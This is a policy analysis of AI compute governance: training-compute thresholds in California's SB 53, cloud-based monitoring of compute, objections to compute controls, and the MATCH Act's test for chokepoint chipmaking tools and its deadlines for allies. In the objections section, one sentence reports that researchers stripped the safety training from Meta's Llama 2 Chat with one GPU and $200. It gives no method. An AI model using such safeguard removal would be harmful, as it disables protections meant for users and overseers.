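Over time, a fixed compute threshold becomes too low in one respect and too high in another. Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Three years after a legislature sets a threshold, the largest runs are 125 times bigger, so many models above it are no longer exceptional. A developer can also match a model that had only just reached the threshold with a twenty-seventh of the compute, and the law doesn't cover the new model. Raising the threshold solves the first problem but makes the second one worse.

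Whether a law should raise or lower its threshold over time therefore depends on its purpose. A law meant for monitoring the few companies at the frontier should raise it, while one meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability would have to lower it and would eventually cover thousands of developers. California chose to focus on the frontier, but AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too and need further legislation.

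Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports another criticism, that companies will be tempted to stay just below a threshold. Training with less compute usually produces a worse model, so the temptation is limited. Distillation, in which a model is trained on data written by a stronger model, is a more attractive way to stay under. California's law counts the compute for a model's original training and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention the compute used to write the training data. The revenue test also leaves a gap, because a start-up with billions from investors and hardly any sales could train a leading model without having to publish a safety framework.

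Regulators also have to rely on developers' own figures for how much compute they used. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check these figures. Cloud companies could help, since they know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. In tests, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A customer could also divide a project among several providers, and many large developers use their own data centres.

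Combining the two control points would make oversight more reliable. The law would base a developer's duties on the amount of compute used for training, and data centres would supply records to check that amount. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers. SB 53 and the New York law cover only developers.

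### Securing a country's own supply

Restrictions do little for a country that fears being cut off. It needs more supply, stocks or alternatives, and those usually take public money. The right measure depends on the input. A government can stockpile a cheap material like gallium, guarantee a buyer for a new refinery's output, or store spare parts for machines it can't replace. For electricity, faster permits may help more than subsidies. Such measures can take many years to work, as Japan's support for the rare-earth producer Lynas did.

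Public money can also buy compute for people who couldn't otherwise afford it. SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Such a cluster doesn't add to the total supply of chips, so while they are scarce, each one the state buys leaves one fewer for other buyers.

A government that plans to deny something to a rival should first secure its own weak points in the supply chain. China answered American chip controls by restricting mineral exports, so the cost of a mineral stockpile is part of the cost of those controls.

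### Objections to governing through compute

The most serious objection is that control over compute gives a government too much power. An official who can switch off chips to stop a dangerous training run could also switch off a political opponent's. Companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors, and hackers who gained control of the switch could disable computers on which people's safety depends. To reduce these risks, Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing and setting legal limits on what officials can do. They also discuss chips that would start a very large training run only with several parties' consent, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. But any one of those parties could then block useful work, and legal limits protect people only as long as the government obeys them.

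This objection is strong against remote switches, which only an extreme danger should justify, but much weaker against a duty to report a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A few companies already control most of the world's cloud computing, so doing nothing would also leave power concentrated.

Monitoring also threatens privacy, since records of what people compute can reveal trade secrets or personal information. Regulators can avoid much of this risk by asking only for quantities. Cloud companies could count the computing hours each large customer uses and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold set far above ordinary use, without looking at the customer's data or code. The risk to commercial secrets is harder to remove, because competitors can learn something even from the size of a training run, and spies would target a government database of such figures.

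Companies that sell chips and tools object that controls reduce the revenue they can spend on research and send their customers to foreign rivals. How much this matters depends on the market. In 2025 Nvidia could sell every chip that TSMC was able to package, so most of the chips it didn't sell in China could go to other buyers. The exception was chips designed for China, and Nvidia had to write off part of its H20 stock. Lost sales would cost much more if demand elsewhere fell. Huawei has been short of memory rather than customers, so extra orders have limited value to it for now.

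The objection is stronger for chipmaking tools, because American toolmakers earn billions of dollars a year in China, and a Chinese toolmaker that wins their customers also gains experience. This is a reason to control only the machines that China is far from being able to make. Banning the simpler machines that it can nearly make already loses American toolmakers sales and may bring forward Chinese replacements by only a year or two.

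Finally, governments may regulate compute because it is easy to count, even where it has little to do with the danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 1e23 operations to train, under a hundredth of the compute for GPT-4. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. A threshold of 1e26 operations would have covered neither project.

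Sastry and colleagues largely accept this and recommend compute controls only where the risk comes from a few very large general models. Compute is a reasonable first filter for those models because more compute has reliably produced more capable systems, and regulators can then test the models themselves. The revoked American order tried to correct for the problem by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models, but a threshold that low also covers far more harmless research. Officials can test any proposed rule by listing the models that worry them most and checking how many it would cover. If the most worrying ones are small biological models, the government should consider another control point, such as the unpublished data on dangerous viruses that developers would need to train them.

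## How can a law name a chokepoint and keep up when it moves?

After choosing a control point, a government has to describe it in a rule that companies and courts can apply. A list of named machines is clear, but it goes out of date when toolmakers change their designs or a rival learns to make one of the machines. A general test lasts longer, but officials have to keep applying it and may do so slowly or badly.

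The MATCH Act, an American bill on chipmaking equipment, combines a test with a list. Senators from both parties announced it on 2 April 2026. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts explained in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) that the bill aims to stop the United States and its allies from selling China and other adversaries "chokepoint" tools that those countries can't build themselves. The House committee text of 20 April, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the procedure in detail.

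### What counts as a chokepoint?

Within 90 days of the act becoming law, and then every year for five years, officials would have to identify all "key chokepoint" chipmaking equipment. The Commerce Department's head of export controls and the Secretary of State would lead the review, together with the Departments of Energy and Defense. A tool or component qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- American export rules apply to it, or could apply to it.
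- No "country of concern" makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to those of the global market leader's product.

The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State can add others from an existing list.

The first condition excludes very few foreign machines. A machine meets it if it has any controlled American content, or if it contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip.

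The second condition is therefore the main test, and it is broader than the usual idea of a chokepoint because it doesn't depend on the number of suppliers. A tool made by ten allied companies would qualify as long as no Chinese company could match the best of them. The test also doesn't depend on how quickly China could catch up, so the wafer-marking lasers that only the United States made in 2019 might have qualified, even though China could readily have developed them. Officials could probably leave out such trivial tools, because the review covers only equipment that "warrants" export controls on national security grounds.

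The committee text doesn't define "high volume" or "comparable", so officials would have to decide during the review how to measure both. If a Chinese company made 30 immersion DUV machines a year, officials could call that a high volume for a new supplier, or a low one compared with the hundreds of foreign machines already in Chinese factories. They would also have to decide how broadly to define each category of equipment. China already makes some lithography machines, so the result could differ for lithography as a whole, for immersion machines, and for immersion machines precise enough for seven-nanometre chips.

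Like the older foreign-availability test, the test compares quantity and quality, but officials would have to apply it every year instead of waiting for a company to complain.

### Looking inside the machines

The review has to consider components as well as whole machines. The committee text gives these examples:

- electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer flat with electric charge
- light sources for DUV lithography
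- certain radio-frequency generators, which power the electrically charged gas in etching and deposition tools
- impedance matching networks, which keep that power from reflecting back to the generator
- certain optics and lasers

Testing components separately helps the law follow a chokepoint up the supply chain. If China mass-produced good immersion machines that contained Japanese lasers, the machines would no longer meet the test, but the lasers still would.

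Officials would report the results to two congressional committees, with the analysis behind each finding. If they left out one of the components above, they would have to explain their method and reasons, and certify that the government has "no information indicating" that the component qualifies. A single doubtful intelligence report could prevent an official from signing, so it would often be easier to list a component than to justify leaving it out.

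(The committee text refers to the wrong paragraph when it sets out this duty, so it is slightly unclear which items the duty covers. A later version corrects the reference.)

The explanations would not have to be public. The report to Congress can have a classified annex, and companies can give officials information in confidence. Companies would still learn of new controls, because the Commerce Department must publish its regulations, but outsiders might not be able to check the reasoning. This is a weakness because much of the evidence would come from toolmakers with money at stake. A company that wants to keep selling to China has a reason to exaggerate what its Chinese rivals can do.

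### The fixed list behind the test

The definitions at the end of the committee text also include a minimum list. It covers equipment, software and parts that already need an American or allied licence for every destination in a country of concern, if officials normally refuse that licence. It also covers two whole categories of the Commerce Department's control list, and part of a third, as they stood on 1 January 2026.

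Everything on the minimum list counts as a chokepoint whatever the test shows, so the annual review can add tools but can't remove the most important ones. The United States controls exports of advanced etching machines, an area where China is already strong. Even if Chinese factories soon made comparable etchers in large numbers, foreign companies would still need a licence that officials would normally refuse.

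The first House draft, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dated 27 March, was stricter in some ways and more flexible in others. It named several kinds of tool and covered them regardless of performance:

- immersion DUV machines
- tools for making the vertical connections through stacked chips
- cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures
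- machines that deposit cobalt

The minimum list in the committee text names none of these. Cryogenic etchers are therefore no longer included automatically, unless one of the control-list categories covers them. Officials could still add them if no Chinese company makes comparable machines in volume.

The first draft also presumed that equipment in the three control-list categories was a chokepoint, but let officials remove an item that didn't qualify. The committee dropped this exception. However, the draft's main test was based on what China could make on the day the act became law, so a tool that China learned to make in 2028 would still have met it. The committee removed that date so that the test can reflect later Chinese progress.

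A third version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June, again changed the standard Chinese tools would have to match, from the market leader's tools to those of the United States and its allies. A Chinese immersion machine as good as Nikon's but worse than ASML's would clearly fall short under the April wording, but officials could argue either way under the June wording.

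### The deadline for allies

The United States can't close most of these chokepoints alone, because many of the machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. In the senators' statement, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill, writing that it would "turn a theoretical chokepoint into a real one".

American diplomats would ask each country that makes chokepoint equipment to adopt two kinds of control. Under the first, the country would normally refuse licences for such equipment to any destination in China, except existing factories owned by companies based elsewhere. Under the second, it would restrict everything it sends to "key" facilities and require a licence to service equipment there. Key facilities include factories that make advanced chips, restricted plants belonging to SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Chinese toolmakers.

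If a country didn't comply in time, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's exports. It could do this through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. The department could lift its controls once the country adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its own.

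The deadlines differ between versions:

| | First House draft, 27 March | House committee text, 20 April | Amendment for the defence bill, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days | up to 60 days |
| Servicing at key facilities | licence required, always refused | licence required | licence required |
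| Expiry | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

The senators' statement and ChinaTalk also give 150 days. The first draft would have allowed allies 240 days with the extension, while the committee allows up to 300.

More time makes an agreement more likely but also gives Chinese buyers longer to stock up. At the 2025 rate, China would import about $34 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in 240 days, though this figure includes many tools that the act wouldn't cover. To grant the extension, officials would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

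Adding components to the list could make agreement harder. Germany makes the optics and lasers for lithography machines, but not the machines themselves. If officials listed those parts, Germany would have to change its rules too.

### Would the machines stop without foreign engineers?

The most disputed part of the bill concerns machines that Chinese factories already own. Unlike their American rivals, ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and they keep full-time staff there to calibrate machines and replace parts. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice.

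ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts expect all these tools to be unusable within a year if the foreign companies' engineers leave. It also gives reasons to doubt this. ASML and Tokyo Electron hired most of these engineers locally in China, and some work for Chinese subcontractors. They could keep repairing the same machines for a new employer, probably for more money. Unauthorised companies also already sell parts for chipmaking machines, sometimes made from leaked designs.

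Parts are probably a bigger problem than people. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and China has not yet proven a replacement for the most advanced ones. According to ChinaTalk, the bill leaves unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers. The committee text is clearer, because it restricts exports of all applicable items to key facilities, and a replacement laser would normally count as an applicable item. It is uncertain whether officials would enforce this restriction.

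The prediction that everything would fail within a year looks too strong. KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials had to stop servicing advanced Chinese factories after the 2022 controls, yet SMIC went on to develop a denser process. This is good evidence that a factory can keep advancing without service from some of its toolmakers, though SMIC may have switched to Japanese or Chinese machines for part of the work. There has been no comparable test for lithography, where the United States makes no competing machines.

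A slow decline would give Chinese toolmakers time to develop replacements. Machines that still run could print less accurately without proper calibration, so yield might fall before the number of working machines does.

The committee's version would also allow some servicing to continue. It makes a licence necessary for servicing without clearly requiring officials to refuse one. However, a clause about annual reports refers to "the same standard" as for exports, which is a presumption of refusal.

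### European opposition and the defence bill

The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least June, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. In late November, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten had called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state news agency. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

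Šefčovič also said there was no leakage from Europe's existing controls. This may be true, but the American complaint is largely about sales and servicing that those controls allow.

The Dutch company ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That seems close to its entire Chinese business, which would bring in about €7 billion a year at its recent rate of sales. The actual loss would be smaller if ASML could still sell older machines to factories that make ordinary chips.

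Allies have refused to comply before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume work, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk argued that the MATCH Act is different because the United States has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and because the dispute threatens companies' profits more than national security. It expected little damage to relations. Opposition has since been broader than that forecast suggests, but no European government has yet said it would order its companies to disobey.

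China also objected in July, when members of Congress moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law.

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Five days later, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) quoted Senator Ruben Gallego as saying that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait. But the text of the defence bill, released that same day, included the act.

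Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, wrote that the House could vote within the week. Chris McGuire, who supports the act, told them its drafters had softened it but it would still block several advanced tools that China can now buy. The final deadlines may therefore differ from the committee's. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass the controls within days.

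### The 2018 search for emerging technologies

Congress had tried a more open-ended approach before. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 told the government to run a continuous process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials had to consider three things:

- how far other countries had developed the technology
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States
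- how well the controls would stop it from spreading abroad

These criteria are sensible, and the MATCH Act's test has no equivalent to the second. But the law didn't define "emerging" or "foundational", and it set no deadline for a first list.

The results came slowly. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 broad categories of emerging technology, including artificial intelligence. It did not ask about foundational technologies until August 2020. In between, it restricted one narrow kind of AI software, for analysing satellite images. The United States had already agreed many of the later controls with other countries. In 2022 the department stopped trying to separate emerging technologies from foundational ones, partly because the distinction caused delays. The chip controls of October 2022, by far the most important for AI, did not come out of this process.

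There can be good reasons to work slowly. A control on "artificial intelligence" in 2018 would have covered a huge amount of harmless research, and it is hard to know which narrower control would have been better. But a government that waits for a complete definition can miss the period when a control would help most.

### Limits on chip performance

The Commerce Department has controlled AI chips with numbers. One of its measures multiplies the number of operations a chip can do, in trillions per second, by the number of bits in each operation. In October 2022 the department restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions:

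$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$$

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did just as much arithmetic but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. It was therefore legal to sell. In October 2023 the department dropped the communication limit and added stricter limits on arithmetic, with one of the lines at 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20:

$$148 \times 16 = 2{,}368$$

The H20 could still read from memory faster than an H100, which made it good at running models. The licence requirement of April 2025 covered the H20 and other chips with similar memory or communication speeds.

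Numerical limits are easy to apply because a company can check its own product against them before selling it, but this also lets a company design a chip that falls just below them. An agency can change the limits quickly if it chooses to. ChinaTalk points out that the Commerce Department updated its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2024, then stopped after the change of administration.

The defence bill would take one of these decisions away from the department by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and similar chips to China for at least 18 months. A short ban suits these chips because they are replaced every year or two.

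### Who decides, and what if nobody does?

| | MATCH Act (committee text) | 2018 law | Chip performance limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule describes | A test and a minimum list | Three broad criteria | Numbers |
| Who applies it | Commerce and State, with Energy and Defense | Several agencies | Commerce |
| How often | Within 90 days, then yearly | Continuously, with no first deadline | When the agency chooses |
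| What leads to removal | Comparable Chinese production in volume, except for the minimum list | The agency may reconsider if an international group hasn't adopted the control after three years | The agency changes the numbers |
| How it binds allies | American controls if they miss the deadline | Proposals to international groups | American rules for foreign chips made with American technology |

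The most important difference is what happens when officials do nothing. Under the 2018 law, a technology stayed uncontrolled. Performance limits stay the same even as chips improve. The MATCH Act's minimum list would apply without any finding by the agencies, and the Commerce Department would have to extend controls to allies' exports unless officials could certify that every ally had complied. Compute thresholds for AI developers can also become outdated if a regulator has the power to change them but no duty to review them.

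An administration that is required to act can still make a bad decision. The administration that applies the test also negotiates with China over trade, and it could interpret "comparable" generously as part of a deal. This is harder to do if Congress asks it specific questions and requires it to give its reasons in writing. ChinaTalk adds that a law can help American negotiators, because they can tell China that only Congress can change it.

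An annual review is probably frequent enough for machines. Under the committee's timetable, regulations come 150 days after the first review. If later reviews followed the same pattern, a tool that became a chokepoint just after one of them could go uncontrolled for about 17 months. China has taken much longer than that to make progress in lithography, though it has moved faster on some simpler tools. A 17-month delay would be far too long for chips, since Nvidia had the A800 ready within weeks of the 2022 rule.

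The MATCH Act is weakest on removing controls. It would expire after five years, though ChinaTalk describes it as carving controls "into stone", and Congress would then have to renew it or leave the controls to the Commerce Department. An act signed at the end of 2026 would last until the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect a viable Chinese immersion machine for seven-nanometre chips before 2032, so the act might expire just before its most important controls need reconsidering. Controls on etchers may need reconsidering before the five years are up. Congress could address both problems by letting officials remove an item from the minimum list after two consecutive reviews found comparable Chinese production, and by giving at least the two committees access to the evidence.

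Threatening allies can produce a rule faster than negotiating in an international group, where members usually have to agree unanimously. But the United States would still depend on Dutch and Japanese officials to check shipments and investigate companies, and they may do this less thoroughly if they think the rule is illegitimate. The June amendment took a small step towards sharing the decision by requiring American officials to consult allies during the review. If allies also helped decide how to measure "high volume" and "comparable", they would have more reason to enforce the rule.
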